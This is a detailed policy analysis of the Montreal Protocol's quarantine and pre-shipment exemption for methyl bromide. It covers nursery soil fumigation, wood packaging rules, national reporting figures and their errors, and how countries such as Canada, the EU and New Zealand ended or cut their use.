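The argument over logs is mostly about substitutes. The UNEP Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Quarantine and Preshipment Taskforce Final Report* (2009) covers lower doses, other fumigants and non-chemical treatments for logs. An exporter can use one of these only if the importing government accepts it. Until then, the exemption continues, and nobody has to prove that the substitute is inadequate.

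### Soil in plant nurseries

The hardest case is soil fumigation for plants that nurseries raise to be planted elsewhere. The United States seems to be the only country that classifies it as quarantine. Australia and Canada had to nominate fumigation for their strawberry runners as a critical use. An American nursery growing the same kind of plant could buy exempt methyl bromide without a tonnage limit, provided the plants were going somewhere with a suitable quarantine rule.

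As EPA described in 2001, Japan required proof that the roots of imported strawberry plants had grown in soil free of quarantine pests. American nurseries fumigated the ground before each transplanting, several times over three to five years. EPA used strawberries as its example in the interim rule, and in 2003 it clarified that tree seedlings and other planting material could also qualify.

The treaty definition can cover soil fumigation, since it applies to "treatments" to keep out quarantine pests and does not exclude soil. The concern is also biologically sound, because roundworms or fungi on a living root end up where they can establish themselves. American law fits less well. Congress exempted methyl bromide used "to fumigate commodities entering or leaving" the country, a state or a smaller district, and a field does not move. EPA dealt with this by looking at the plants that would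 later leave.

The exemption set fairly narrow conditions for nursery plants. The plants must travel with their roots from one locality to another for replanting, and the destination must have an official rule requiring the underground parts to be free of quarantine pests. A strawberry fruit grower cannot use the exemption by shipping berries to Japan. Even so, fumigation for nursery plants is less closely tied to quarantine pests than fumigation of a shipping container. It also controls ordinary weeds and diseases and gives the nursery healthier plants to sell, so a grower may well have wanted it without the foreign rule.

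The plants take so long to grow that a grower may fumigate them for sale to Japan but later sell them to a region with no relevant rule, perhaps because prices have changed. EPA decided that the gas would then no longer qualify. The grower would have to buy and retire production allowances for an equivalent amount of any ozone-depleting substance, or destroy an equivalent amount of one. This remedy is sensible because it makes up for the extra damage, but it works only if somebody connects the treatment with a sale that may take place years later.

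EPA had also worried about cheating. In 2001 it described a farm with a small nursery in one corner and fruit in the next field, where inspectors would struggle to tell which soil had received the exempt gas. Two years later, three commenters said that nurseries were rarely, if ever, close to other crops, and EPA considered its concern "alleviated". Those comments were thin evidence for dropping the concern, although EPA promised to keep watching.

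Other parties also questioned the classification. They asked the UNEP Technology and Economic Assessment Panel to identify uses that some governments treated as quarantine or pre-shipment and others did not, and the panel included soil fumigation before planting. It published replies from the United States, Thailand and Vietnam in 2009. The parties have never ruled that the American reading is wrong.

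The International Plant Protection Convention, the treaty under which governments agree plant-health standards, recognises "regulated non-quarantine pests" as well as quarantine pests. These may already be common but do unacceptable economic harm when they arrive on plants for planting. All three commenters on the convention's definition of official control, which covers such pests, wanted EPA to adopt it. EPA declined, noting that the ozone treaty's parties had seen the difference between the definitions in 1998 and kept their own wording. So a nursery can claim the exemption for a pest that the destination lacks or is officially containing, but not for an ordinary soil disease that both places already have.

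### Section 419 and requests from the states

In 2002 Congress opened another possible route by adding section 419 to the Plant Protection Act. The section, *§7719 Methyl bromide* in the U.S. Code, lets state, local and tribal authorities that require a methyl bromide treatment ask the Secretary of Agriculture to recognise it as an official control or official requirement. The Secretary must refuse if a registered, effective and economically feasible alternative is available. Congress also ordered a public registry of approved requirements within 180 days, by November 2002.

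The Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), which handles plant quarantine for the Department of Agriculture, did not propose rules until August 2004. Its *Methyl Bromide; Official Quarantine Uses* (2004) proposed a definition that departs from the treaty's in two ways. It covers pests that are present but not widely distributed, even if they are not under official control. It also covers official quarantine requirements against "economic plant pests" in planting material, a category close to the common pests that EPA had excluded a year earlier.

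The proposal was stricter than the treaty on alternatives. APHIS would treat an alternative as economically feasible unless it made trade in the product "prohibitively expensive". More alternatives would pass that test than would meet the Methyl Bromide Committee's threshold for critical uses. APHIS also planned to review an approved use whenever EPA registered a new pesticide that could replace methyl bromide, and to withdraw its recognition of that use if the replacement worked. Neither the treaty definitions nor EPA's 2003 reading of them contained such a test.

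The effect on the amount of gas was very uncertain. In APHIS's *Rule for Recognizing Uses of Methyl Bromide as Official Quarantine Use* (2004), an environmental assessment, the agency worked through three ways of applying the law:

| Approach to state, local and tribal requests | Estimated American use (tonnes a year) | Share of 1996 use |
|---|---|---|
| Accept almost all of them | 17,762 | 84% |
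| Accept formal legal requirements and remove them as alternatives appear | 3,511 to 7,021 | 17% to 33% |
| Accept only pests under federal regulation | 3,383 | 16% |

The figures measure different things. The first excludes existing quarantine and pre-shipment treatments, which would add to the total. The last includes feedstock, and without it the estimate falls to about 1,900 tonnes. Still, the highest estimate is about twice the 8,942 tonnes that the parties agreed in March 2004 for American critical uses in 2005. For that estimate, APHIS assumed that the United States would need no critical-use exemptions, presumably because growers would get their methyl bromide under state quarantine rules instead.

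That outcome would have been hard to reconcile with the law's own test on alternatives, and APHIS stressed its commitment to reducing reliance on methyl bromide. It expected only ten requests a year, and said that EPA would still decide what was exempt and that section 419 might only redirect research. *Administration Fails to Stop Foreign Pest Invasions* (2004), from the environmental group NRDC, described the proposal as a way for farmers to exceed even the critical-use amounts. APHIS seems never to have issued a final rule, though section 419 was still in force in April 2026. The estimates are useful mainly because they show how much the exempt quantity could vary within one country and under one statute, depending on which requests officials accepted.

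### Pallets and crates

A standard set outside the ozone treaty also created new demand for methyl bromide. Beetles travel inside the untreated wood of pallets, crates and packing blocks. On 15 March 2002, the plant-protection convention's governing body approved ISPM 15, a common standard for wood packaging. According to Woodroffe (2016), the American version, in force from September 2005, required shippers to treat wood packaging with heat or methyl bromide.

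The treaty definition covers the fumigation fairly well, because governments require the treatment to keep wood-boring insects out of countries that lack them. No one has to find an insect in a particular pallet first. But the standard also lists heat as an acceptable treatment, so a shipper can claim the exemption even though an officially approved alternative is available.

NRDC called this a misuse of a small exemption. It cited a Department of Agriculture estimate that the rule could add up to 102,000 tonnes a year to world methyl bromide use, compared with about 10,000 tonnes then used for quarantine. NRDC preferred packaging made of plywood, particle board, plastic or metal, which cannot carry the insects.

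The feared surge did not happen. All quarantine and pre-shipment uses together consumed about 8,000 tonnes in 2024, so the upper estimate was far too high, and most shippers presumably found other ways to comply. APHIS (2007) later refined its forecast. Still, there was a real risk that the standard would increase exempt use without any vote by the ozone treaty's parties.

NRDC, California and New York sued the Department of Agriculture in 2005, according to Courthouse News. The California Attorney General argued in the complaint that the treatments did not kill every pest, that some shippers certified treatments they had never carried out, and that phasing out raw wood would work better. The complaint attributed all three points to APHIS's own findings. The Second Circuit upheld the rule in *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. U.S. Department of Agriculture* (2010), finding that the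 department had considered all reasonable alternatives and had not acted arbitrarily. The decision rested on American environmental and plant-protection law, so it did not settle how parties to the ozone treaty should classify pallets.

### The case for a broad reading

The best argument for reading the exemption generously is that a single pest can do enormous, lasting damage. The emerald ash borer, a beetle that arrived in cargo from Asia, has killed millions of ash trees in North America. For comparison, EPA estimated in 2003 that the exemption covered 1,787 to 2,552 tonnes of methyl bromide a year in the United States, worth $12 million to $17 million at the market price. An official who refuses one treatment to save a few kilograms of gas could let in a pest that causes losses many times larger than the value of a whole year's exempt use.

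An escaped pest can also increase methyl bromide use. EPA cited an infestation of Mediterranean snails at the port of Houston, where one fumigator needed 21,000 pounds in seven and a half weeks, about three times its usual rate of 40,000 to 50,000 pounds a year. EPA feared that without an exemption, dockworkers might unload infested cargo before anyone discovered that no gas was available to treat it.

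Exporters have a separate argument for the exemption, because refusing it would punish them for import rules they have no power to change. For almost six decades the United States required fumigation of Chilean table grapes, and until recently the gas had to be methyl bromide, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025). A Chilean exporter with a better treatment could not use it on grapes bound for the United States until American officials agreed.

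Governments have sometimes concluded more from these arguments than they justify. The danger of an invasion is a reason to kill the pest, but not to choose methyl bromide over heat where heat works. It also doesn't justify treating for insects that already live in both countries. The Houston outbreak began before the ban, so it shows what an infestation costs but not what happens when fumigators run out of methyl bromide. EPA's dollar figures also leave out the damage to the ozone layer. The exporter's argument is sound for the exporter but much weaker for the importing government, which wrote the rule and could accept another treatment.

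### Different needs under one exemption

The Methyl Bromide Committee now judges quarantine and pre-shipment uses separately. It considers a long-term need for methyl bromide plausible in quarantine, but finds the alternatives at least as effective as methyl bromide for pre-shipment.

The difference comes largely from the pests. Quarantine officials try to keep out pests that are absent or confined to a small area, and a few survivors could start a new population. They therefore want strong evidence, for each combination of pest and product, that a replacement kills nearly every pest. In its 2009 task force report, the UNEP Technology and Economic Assessment Panel named the lack of such data as an obstacle to replacing methyl bromide. New pests can also appear for which nobody has tested an alternative.

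Pre-shipment treatments deal with non-quarantine pests, typically common insects in grain. If some survive, the cargo may fail inspection and need another treatment, but the insects are unlikely to cause a new problem in the importing country. Exporters can plan for that risk by using another fumigant, if the importing government's rule allows one. In 2009, the task force discussed alternatives for grain under separate headings for quarantine and pre-shipment.

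The treaty excludes both quarantine and pre-shipment uses from the count in the same sentence, without distinguishing between them. A government therefore needs no more justification for treating wheat against common weevils, a pre-shipment use, than for treating it against the khapra beetle, a quarantine use.

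## Counting an exempt use that has no limit

Parties may use as much methyl bromide as they like for quarantine and pre-shipment, but they have to report how much they use. Worldwide, this exempt consumption was almost a third lower in tonnes in 2024 than in the early 2000s, contrary to the common claim that it grew because nothing limited it. Exempt use grew steeply in some countries, mostly in Asia. The exempt share of all methyl bromide use also rose, from about a tenth to nearly all of it, because the other uses ended.

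### World totals since 1999

These are the reported totals for exempt uses, in metric tonnes, from the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (2009), the Ozone Secretariat's *Written reports from relevant international organizations* (2019) and UNEP's 2026 report:

| Year | Production | Consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 11,950 | 12,425 |
| 2003 | 10,246 | 12,286 |
| 2006 | 10,275 | 12,207 |
| 2007 | 12,984 | about 10,700 |
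| 2017 | 10,217 | about 10,000 |
| 2023 | 8,026 | 7,968 |
| 2024 | 8,935 | about 8,000 |

Consumption peaked in 1999, 2003 and 2006, so comparing 2024 with any of those years exaggerates the fall. The average for 2002 to 2007, about 11,650 tonnes a year, is a fairer starting point, and consumption in 2024 was 31 percent below it.

Much of that fall happened between 2021 and 2022. Article 5 parties consumed 5,922 tonnes in 2021, which was 57 percent of the total (Ozone Secretariat 2023), so world consumption that year was about 10,400 tonnes. In 2022 it was 8,126 tonnes, the sum of the figures in Ozone Secretariat (2024). New Zealand accounts for more than a third of the drop, since its consumption went from 857 tonnes to 6, though some of that fumigation has moved to India. Consumption has been roughly level since then. It rose by only about 35 tonnes in 2024, when increases in Australia,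 China, India, Mexico and Pakistan slightly outweighed decreases elsewhere, including a large one in Vietnam.

The belief that exempt use grew comes partly from the choice of starting year. The panel's lowest total is just under 8,000 tonnes, for 1998, and its total for 1999 is more than 50 percent higher. But the panel's country table has no figure for the United States in 1998, while it lists 4,038 tonnes for 1999. Without the United States, the 1999 total would be about 8,400 tonnes. Most of the apparent jump therefore comes from the missing American figure, and 1999 is the earliest reliable starting year.

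The evidence of growth was better in 2005, the year the ban took effect in developed countries. Production for exempt uses rose by 30 percent, from 10,660 to 13,815 tonnes, which gave some reason to suspect that growers were getting methyl bromide labelled for exempt uses. Production dropped back in 2006 and rose again in 2007, and over those three years it averaged 15 percent more than in the previous three. The swings came mainly from Israel. The panel could not explain them, but thought changes in stocks were a possible cause. The increase did not last, and by 2017 production was back to about 10,200 tonnes.

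### Growth in some countries

Between 2000 and 2007, exempt consumption in Asia's Article 5 parties rose by about 430 tonnes a year. China's consumption rose from 889 tonnes in 1999 to 1,855 in 2007, and Vietnam's from 380 to 677. China has since cut its consumption sharply, but India's has kept growing, from 210 tonnes in 1999 to 361 in 2007 and 1,706 in 2024. The United States now consumes slightly less than India, at about 1,600 tonnes a year. India and the United States together account for about 41 percent of the world total.

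The United States consumed 4,038 tonnes in 1999. The European Union's consumption fell from 1,328 tonnes that year to 194 in 2007, and it ended all use of methyl bromide in 2010. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the European Union, the United States, Japan, Brazil and Indonesia had together cut their consumption by about 3,500 tonnes by 2017, but increases in other countries had cancelled this out.

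| Year | Article 5 parties (tonnes) | Developed-country parties (tonnes) | Article 5 share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | about 4,700 | 7,536 | 38% |
| 2007 | 5,803 | 4,949 | 54% |
| 2021 | 5,922 | about 4,500 | 57% |
| 2022 | 5,027 | 3,099 | 62% |
| 2024 | 5,251 | 2,752 | 66% |

Article 5 (developing-country) parties now use nearly twice as much as developed-country parties, but less than they did in 2007. The ratio rose because developed countries cut their consumption by 44 percent after that year. Article 5 parties overtook developed countries in 2007 more because developed-country consumption fell than because their own grew. American consumption alone fell by 2,159 tonnes that year, from an unusually high 5,089.

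These figures also don't show which country required the treatment. Each tonne is counted in the country where a company makes or imports it, but the fumigation is often required by another country's rules. In 2007, at least 84 percent of New Zealand's exempt use was on exports, to meet the importing countries' requirements. In the United States, about half of the 498 tonnes that fumigators used on commodities in 2004 was for exports.

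When governments change where cargo must be treated, methyl bromide consumption moves too. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel described plant-health agencies that wanted goods fumigated before export, to keep pests from reaching the border. Australia, for example, accredited fumigators in several Asian countries, whose work replaced treatments at Australian ports. More recently, some fumigation has moved from rich exporters to poorer importers, as with New Zealand's logs in India. Both changes raise the consumption recorded for Article 5 countries without necessarily increasing total fumigation.

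### The year exempt use overtook controlled use

The panel estimated that exempt uses took 28 percent of the world's methyl bromide by 2002. In 2007 companies made more for exempt uses than for controlled ones for the first time, 12,984 tonnes compared with 12,875. In 2017 exempt consumption was 70 times controlled consumption. By early 2024 critical uses took less than 40 tonnes a year, so the exempt share was above 99 percent.

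Exempt production exceeded controlled production by only 109 tonnes in 2007, far less than the usual yearly swing in exempt production. If companies had made no more for exempt uses than in 2006, controlled production would still have been larger. But controlled production was falling so fast that exempt production would probably have overtaken it only a year or so later.

Even if exempt use had stayed at 10,000 tonnes throughout, its share would have approached 100 percent once the controlled uses ended, so the rising share is weak evidence that exempt use grew out of control. The share does show where the remaining reductions are. The Ozone Secretariat calls ending emissions from quarantine and pre-shipment uses the largest short-term gain still available for the ozone layer.

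Weighted for ozone depletion, the 2024 total is about 4,800 tonnes (8,003 × 0.6). That is slightly more than the 4,390 weighted tonnes of CFCs that the United States asked to exempt for asthma inhalers in 1996. The treaty's method overstates emissions from quarantine fumigation a little, because it counts all of the gas as escaping. The panel estimated in 2009 that about 80 percent escaped and that the rest mostly broke down or stayed in the treated goods. On that basis, weighted emissions are about 3,800 tonnes a year.

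### What governments must report

The parties built up the reporting duty in steps. In 1997 they revised the official forms and told governments to enter the amount consumed for quarantine and pre-shipment, as the treaty calculates it, not the amount fumigators used. In 1999 they wrote the duty into the treaty through the Beijing Amendment, which took effect for each party in 2002 or 90 days after it ratified, whichever was later. Some parties had still not ratified it in 2009. In 2008 the parties urged governments that had not yet reported to do so by April 2009, and asked the Secretariat to publish each party's figures, which had not been public before.

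Governments have nine months after the end of the year to send in their data, according to the Ozone Secretariat. About 50 parties have reported exempt use in the past five years, and 151 have at some point since 1986. Seventeen countries account for about 94 percent of the world total, so gaps in the small users' data have little effect on it, but a mistake by one large user can change it a lot.

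The yearly report gives quantities but not the goods treated or the pests. In 1999 the parties urged governments to keep track of exempt use by commodity, and the panel later surveyed them. The 2004 survey and later replies covered about 65 percent of consumption, in widely varying detail. From these and its members' own knowledge, the panel put together a breakdown for 2007:

| Purpose | Tonnes |
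|---|---|
| Quarantine against plant pests in international trade | 5,486 |
| Quarantine against carriers of human and animal disease, and other uses | 100 |
| Quarantine within a country, including some soil treatment | 1,200 |
| Pre-shipment | 1,700 |
| No identified use | 2,128 |
| Total reported consumption | 10,614 |

The panel could not match a fifth of the gas to any use, though some of it may have been in storage. The estimate for pre-shipment is also rough. Without regular data on why the gas is used, nobody can tell whether a country's increase came from new quarantine pests or from ordinary grain insects. For the disputed soil treatment in American nurseries, the committee still relies on a 2009 figure of up to 1,476 tonnes. It believes this use has since fallen but has no accurate information.

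### Errors and gaps in the figures

Russia first reported 1,600 tonnes of exempt consumption for 2002 and later corrected the figure to 214 tonnes. That error alone would have raised the world total by about 12 percent. The Methyl Bromide Committee again found several errors in the most recent data and needed the Secretariat's help to correct them. According to UNEP's 2026 report, these errors suggest that some governments have trouble with reporting.

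Classification is part of the problem. In 2019 the Ozone Secretariat noted that some parties found it hard to tell exempt uses from controlled ones, and appeared to have wrongly reported some use as exempt. If a controlled use were reported as exempt, the treaty total for methyl bromide would still be right, but that use would have escaped the ban.

In Central America, a regional body for plant and animal health known by its Spanish initials, OIRSA, provides quarantine services for nine countries and handles all their methyl bromide imports. El Salvador, where OIRSA has its headquarters, reported around 200 tonnes a year from 2015 to 2023, which is a lot for a small country. The committee suspects that this figure combines the use of several members. Mexico, Guatemala, Honduras, Nicaragua and Costa Rica also report separately, while Panama and Belize report nothing, so some gas could be counted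 twice or under the wrong country. El Salvador's figure fell to 75 tonnes in 2024, but nobody can tell whether fumigators used less without knowing what the figure covers. The uncertainty affects at most 2 or 3 percent of the world total.

The gap between production and consumption is larger. In 2024 companies made 8,935 tonnes for exempt uses, but governments reported consumption of only 8,003 tonnes, about 900 fewer. The two world totals should match, because one country's exports are another's imports, so trade cancels out.

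The panel suggested that stock changes caused similar gaps in earlier years. They could do so only if some governments report what their fumigators used, because the treaty's measure of consumption already includes stored gas. A simpler explanation is that the exporter and importer record the same shipment in different years. If India ships 100 tonnes in December and the buyer's customs office records them in January, India subtracts them in one year and the buyer adds them in the next. An importer that reports nothing, or enters the gas as a controlled use, would also leave a gap, but that gap would not close later.

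Past figures suggest that timing is the likelier explanation for the gap between production and consumption. The two differed by more than 1,000 tonnes a year between 2002 and 2007, but over the whole period production came to 69,265 tonnes and consumption to 69,882, a difference of less than 1 percent. In 2023 the gap was 58 tonnes. A gap of 900 tonnes in one year is therefore weak evidence of missing use, but timing would not easily explain a gap of that size every year.

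The formula can give a negative number for a single country. Ukraine once reported consumption of minus 356 tonnes because it exported more that year than it made and imported combined. In a 2022 decision published by UNEP, the parties noted that the committee's information probably did not show all the stocks of methyl bromide that companies held worldwide for controlled and exempt uses.

Production data will soon change too. India and the United States make over three-quarters of the gas for exempt uses, and the only American producer has said it will stop at the end of 2026. American consumption will not necessarily fall, since importers can buy the gas elsewhere.

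### A check against the air

Atmospheric measurements provide an independent check on what governments report. The amount of methyl bromide in the air fell for two decades as controlled uses ended, but since 2019 the decline has slowed or stopped. UNEP's 2026 report attributes emissions of 6,000 to 7,000 tonnes a year to exempt uses, but that range is about what one gets by taking 80 percent of reported consumption, so it does not independently confirm the reports. *Unexplained high and persistent methyl bromide emissions in China* (Hu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) used air samples from ten sites and a model of the winds to estimate that China emitted about 9,200 tonnes a year between 2011 and 2020. The paper's inventory of known sources, including rice paddies and salt marshes, came to 3,700 tonnes. It suggests that the other 5,500 tonnes could come from illegal production (which the authorities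 had uncovered several times), natural sources that release more than scientists assumed, or unidentified sources. The inventory also put China's emissions from exempt uses at 1,960 tonnes a year, more than twice the 910 implied by China's reports to the treaty. The unexplained amount is nearly as large as the estimated emissions from all reported exempt use in the world, so the reported totals could be missing a lot. But the study could not determine how much of it came from human activity, or how much of that came from quarantine.

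### Unreported or misclassified in California?

The 2026 report also warns that unreported use may be continuing for controlled purposes. It cites *Exceptional use* (Ornelas Van Horne and Johnston, 2026), a study of California's pesticide records for 2016 to 2022. The records showed methyl bromide use in 36 of the state's 58 counties, under 59 types of application, including fruit, vegetables, soil, nurseries, landscape maintenance, structural pest control and cargo fumigation.

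Those uses were reported, at least to California, since the study is based on reports that people applying the gas must file with the state. The study did not compare those records with what the United States told the treaty's Secretariat. Treaty figures come from production and trade, so they should already include a tonne later used on a vegetable field. If the supplier had sold that tonne for quarantine, it would be in the total but in the wrong category.

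The study therefore leaves it unclear whether some of the recorded uses were exempt. An entry under "soil" could be a nursery treatment that American rules exempt or a use that the ban forbids. Landscape maintenance is harder to fit under the exemption. The authors warn that applicators may have entered wrong or inconsistent codes, and they call for audits. To determine whether a use was exempt, an inspector would have to compare individual applications with the official requirement that the fumigator relied on.

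The cargo records look more reliable. Los Angeles County used about 270 tonnes over the seven years for fumigation outside farming, 46 percent of the state's total for that category. Most of it was used between January and April, when grapes arrive from Chile and Peru, which is consistent with quarantine treatment. In 2023 the monthly amounts also tended to rise and fall with the concentration of the gas at an air monitor in Long Beach (a correlation of 0.69). This suggests that the reports track real releases, although it is only one year of data from one monitor close to two fumigation sites.

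### Less frequent expert reports

At their meeting in Kigali in November 2026, the parties decided that the Methyl Bromide Committee need report only every two years, unless the parties specifically need it to report more often. The Ozone Secretariat's account of the meeting lists this among several changes to the expert bodies, made while the parties were also looking for savings. The decision applies only to the committee, so governments must still submit their figures every year.

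The change is understandable, because the committee has less to review now that requests for critical uses have ended. But the committee is also the body that notices when a country's exempt figure looks wrong, and it may now take longer to raise the problem in public. At the same meeting, the parties failed to agree on proposals to improve data reporting and import licensing, or on how to run new atmospheric monitoring stations in regions that have few.

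## How exempt uses were ended or reduced

The parties approved about 16,050 tonnes of critical uses for 2005 and 2.85 tonnes for 2025, and in 2026 no government asked for any. Quarantine and pre-shipment use shrank much less. No treaty limit required cuts to it, so countries made them individually, often for reasons that had little to do with ozone.

### The last critical uses

These are the approved totals, mostly from a series that the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel published in 2024:

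| Year of use | Approved critical uses (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| 2005 | about 16,050 |
| 2008 | 6,990 |
| 2011 | 2,343 |
| 2014 | 484 |
| 2015 | 745 |
| 2018 | 244 |
| 2022 | 44 |
| 2025 | 2.85 |

By 2014 the total had fallen to 3 percent of the 2005 amount. It rose in 2015 because the ban took effect for the Article 5 parties that year, and some of them also requested exemptions.

The last American exemptions ran until the end of 2016. In *Decision XXVI/6* of the Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol, governments allowed the United States 231.54 tonnes of methyl bromide for strawberry fields and 3.24 tonnes for cured pork for that year. The exemption for tomatoes, the largest American use in 2005, had ended earlier.

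The same decision contains the first exemptions for Article 5 parties. For 2015, Argentina received 134.3 tonnes for strawberries, tomatoes and peppers, China 114 tonnes for ginger, and Mexico 85 tonnes for strawberry and raspberry nurseries. The Methyl Bromide Committee's co-chairs could justify an amount for Argentina only after its delegation brought more information to the meeting.

Those three exemptions came to 333 tonnes, about 2 percent of the Article 5 parties' combined baseline. The United States' first exemptions had come to 37 percent of its own baseline. Article 5 parties had ten more years to prepare, and they had funding from the Multilateral Fund. By the end of 2013, according to Pizano, the fund had approved over $120 million for 239 methyl bromide projects, or at least $7,500 for each tonne of the baseline.

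Most of these exemptions were short. UNEP's list for 2019 no longer includes China or Mexico, and Argentina's exemption had fallen to 41 tonnes. South Africa was also allowed 41 tonnes that year, nearly all of it for fumigating houses, and its 2022 request was meant to be its last.

The last nomination was probably Canada's, submitted in 2024 for use in 2025. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *2026 TEAP Progress Report* (2026) gives the date as 2025, which is probably the year of use. In *Decision XXXVI/8* of the Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol, the other governments noted that Canada had "fully committed itself" to not requesting an exemption for 2026.

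The end of the exemptions doesn't prove that every grower has switched. In its 2024 review, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel warned that users may have been using gas bought before the ban. It thought that Article 5 countries might still hold about 1,000 tonnes of this gas, some 350 times Canada's last exemption. In practice, only governments that apply for exemptions account for their stocks, so a country's stocks can go unreported once it stops applying. The committee did not know what had happened to the stocks of earlier applicants, or whether users who had relied on old gas would later ask for an exemption.

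### Strawberry runners in Australia and Canada

The exemption for strawberry runners outlasted nearly all the others. Australia's fell only slightly, from 29.76 tonnes for 2016 to 28.98 for 2020. In 2018 Australia told the other parties that it would switch to alternatives if trials in 2018 and 2019 succeeded and regulators registered the products. The growers could run the trials but did not control registration. In the 2022 round Australia asked for about 14.5 tonnes, half the earlier amount, and by the 2024 round Canada was the only applicant.

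Canada's use is the better documented of the two. Its approvals for the nursery on Prince Edward Island ran as follows:

| Year | Approved (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| 2005 | 14.79 |
| 2010 | 7.46 |
| 2011 | 5.26 |
| 2020 | 5.26 |
| 2022 | 5.02 |
| 2023 | 4.65 |
| 2024 | 3.86 |
| 2025 | 2.85 |

The use continued mainly because the province would not let the grower use chloropicrin alone, for fear of contaminating groundwater. Other governments had pressed Canada on this point for years, and by 2014 they had asked it to submit its assessment of chloropicrin's effect on groundwater. The province's ban was still in place ten years later.

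So the use ended by the other route, growing the plants without soil, once the government stopped treating the extra cost as a reason to wait. The timing suggests that outside pressure helped. The approved amount fell by 5 percent in the 11 years to 2022. That year the committee at first declined to assess the nomination because Canada had no date for ending the use, and the amount fell by 43 percent over the next three years. Soilless growing had also become cheaper by then, so it is hard to say how much the committee's refusal contributed.

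Canada has since made it harder to return to methyl bromide. In June 2025, its pesticide regulator cancelled all use of the chemical to fumigate soil before planting, effective immediately, according to Farms.com's *Do you use Methyl bromide and its associated end-use products?* (2025).

American nurseries that grow the same kind of plant can still fumigate their soil as a quarantine use. All fifty states have official controls on plants for propagation, according to NAPPO's *Alternatives to Methyl Bromide*, a 2025 discussion document from the joint organisation of the Canadian, Mexican and American plant-health agencies. A nursery that ships its plants can therefore often cite a rule that its fumigation satisfies.

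### What happened to American growers

The market disruption that nominating governments predicted does not seem to have happened. Wolverton had already found in a review that EPA's forecast of losses for California strawberries was too pessimistic.

The exemptions themselves provide a cruder check, which also covers tomatoes. By 2016 the exemption for American tomatoes had ended, and the one for strawberries was 87 percent smaller than the amount agreed in March 2004. The United States could have submitted a new nomination in any later January but did not. Growers who had lobbied hard in 2004 would probably have demanded one if either market had collapsed.

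The loss of methyl bromide hurt some growers. *Impacts of the Ban on the Soil-Applied Fumigant Methyl Bromide* describes the change as challenging for farmers, especially in crops where diseases that the gas had controlled became serious problems. In California's strawberry fields, these include Fusarium wilt and charcoal rot, two soil-borne fungal diseases that can kill the plants. The paper also reports some unexpected benefits for science and the environment.

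The growers' technical claim has held up better than the economic forecast. The California Department of Pesticide Regulation's *DPR Releases Final Findings from State-Funded Fumigant Alternatives Study* (2026) reports that no existing alternative can directly replace either methyl bromide before planting or a second group of fumigants, which work by releasing methyl isothiocyanate gas. That finding came ten years after the last American exemption. Growers evidently managed with combinations of treatments that were each worse than methyl bromide in some respect. Losing an input may not disrupt the market even when no alternative matches it, which is presumably why the parties wrote two tests in 1997 instead of one.

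However, fruit growers buy their young plants from nurseries, some of which still fumigate with exempt methyl bromide. The fruit farms have therefore shown that they can do without the gas in their own fields, but not that the whole strawberry industry can. Methyl bromide also remains common in California for other purposes. Users applied more than 12 million pounds (about 5,400 tonnes) there between 2016 and 2023, according to Briscoe (2026), in *Long-Banned Pesticide Still Showing Up In Long Beach And Other Communities*. That total combines use on cargo, use in nurseries and, in 2016, the last critical uses.

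### The European ban

The European Union ended quarantine and pre-shipment use by banning all use of methyl bromide in 2010. Most of the reduction had already happened by 2007, so the ban itself probably removed no more than about 15 percent of the 1999 amount.

After the ban, European exporters still had to meet other countries' pest requirements. China, for example, requires logs and containers to be free of insects. Exporters turned to sulfuryl fluoride, another fumigant, which does not deplete ozone as methyl bromide does but warms the climate 4,480 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel reports that European authorities became alarmed at how much of it exporters were using. In 2024 the European Union banned it for preserving wood and controlling insects, citing health risks and a lack of data on how well it worked. Exporters are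 now considering stripping the bark from logs or treating them with water, and some projects aim to recapture the gas.

The ban was still a success for the ozone layer, and it also prompted Canada to carry out a special review of methyl bromide. Canada then kept its quarantine exemption but tightened the conditions. Within 24 months, fumigators must keep workers' exposure below 1 part per million instead of 3, monitor the air and set up buffer zones.

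Canada also applies a test of need to quarantine uses, which the treaty does not. According to NAPPO, companies that want a permit to use methyl bromide must show that no other viable treatment exists. A government can run its quarantine exemption much like a critical-use exemption within its own borders, without waiting for the other parties to agree.

### New Zealand's logs

New Zealand made the sharpest cut. Its reported consumption fell from 857 tonnes in 2021 to 6 in 2022, and was still only 26 in 2024. Several changes contributed, most of them affecting logs for export.

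To protect workers' health, New Zealand lowered the limit for methyl bromide in the air from 5 parts per million to 1. A lower limit means fumigators have to keep a wider empty zone around each treatment, and ports have little room to spare. Fumigators responded by capturing the gas on activated carbon after use. At the port of Tauranga, the fumigation company says this stops 98 percent of emissions, so only 0.8 of the 40 tonnes used on export logs escapes.

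Recapture explains the fall in emissions better than the fall in consumption. Under the treaty, imported gas counts as consumption even if it is captured after fumigation. But treatment with methyl bromide now costs twice as much, which has made stripping the bark, where many of the insects live, a competitive alternative. New Zealand also changed its rules on the air space above the logs, so fumigators can reach the required concentration with less gas.

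Phosphine is the other main substitute. On ships bound for China, fumigators treat the logs in the hold with phosphine during the voyage, while exporters remove the bark from logs that travel on deck. The older method uses tablets or bags of aluminium phosphide, which react with moisture and release phosphine over several days. In the newer method, fumigators feed pure phosphine from cylinders through a diluter and circulate it around the hold, which gives better control of the dose and the fire risk. China and New Zealand have both approved the newer method, and exporters combined it with debarking on 50 shipments in the first three months of 2026.

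The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel estimates that phosphine treatment in the hold already replaces about 2,000 tonnes of methyl bromide a year, based on the 19.2 million cubic metres of logs exported to China in 2025. New Zealand consumed less than half that much methyl bromide in 2021, so most of the 2,000 tonnes cannot be part of the cut since then. It must instead be methyl bromide that exporters would need if phosphine were not available.

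Some of New Zealand's fumigation moved to India. After negotiations between the two countries, logs shipped to India can now be fumigated in the ship's hold on arrival. India's consumption in 2024 was 10 percent higher than in the previous three years, a rise of roughly 155 tonnes. New Zealand's fell by 831 tonnes between 2021 and 2024. Even if India's whole increase was used on New Zealand logs, it would account for less than a fifth of that fall, unless Indian fumigators were cutting other uses at the same time. So the cut was mostly real, although nobody has worked out how much of it came from bark removal, phosphine, smaller doses and the move to India.

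The reported figures can change greatly because of trade alone. Uruguay, whose logs India wants fumigated before shipping, reported 142 tonnes of methyl bromide in 2022, when its exports of round wood to India grew, and 78 tonnes in 2023, when they shrank.

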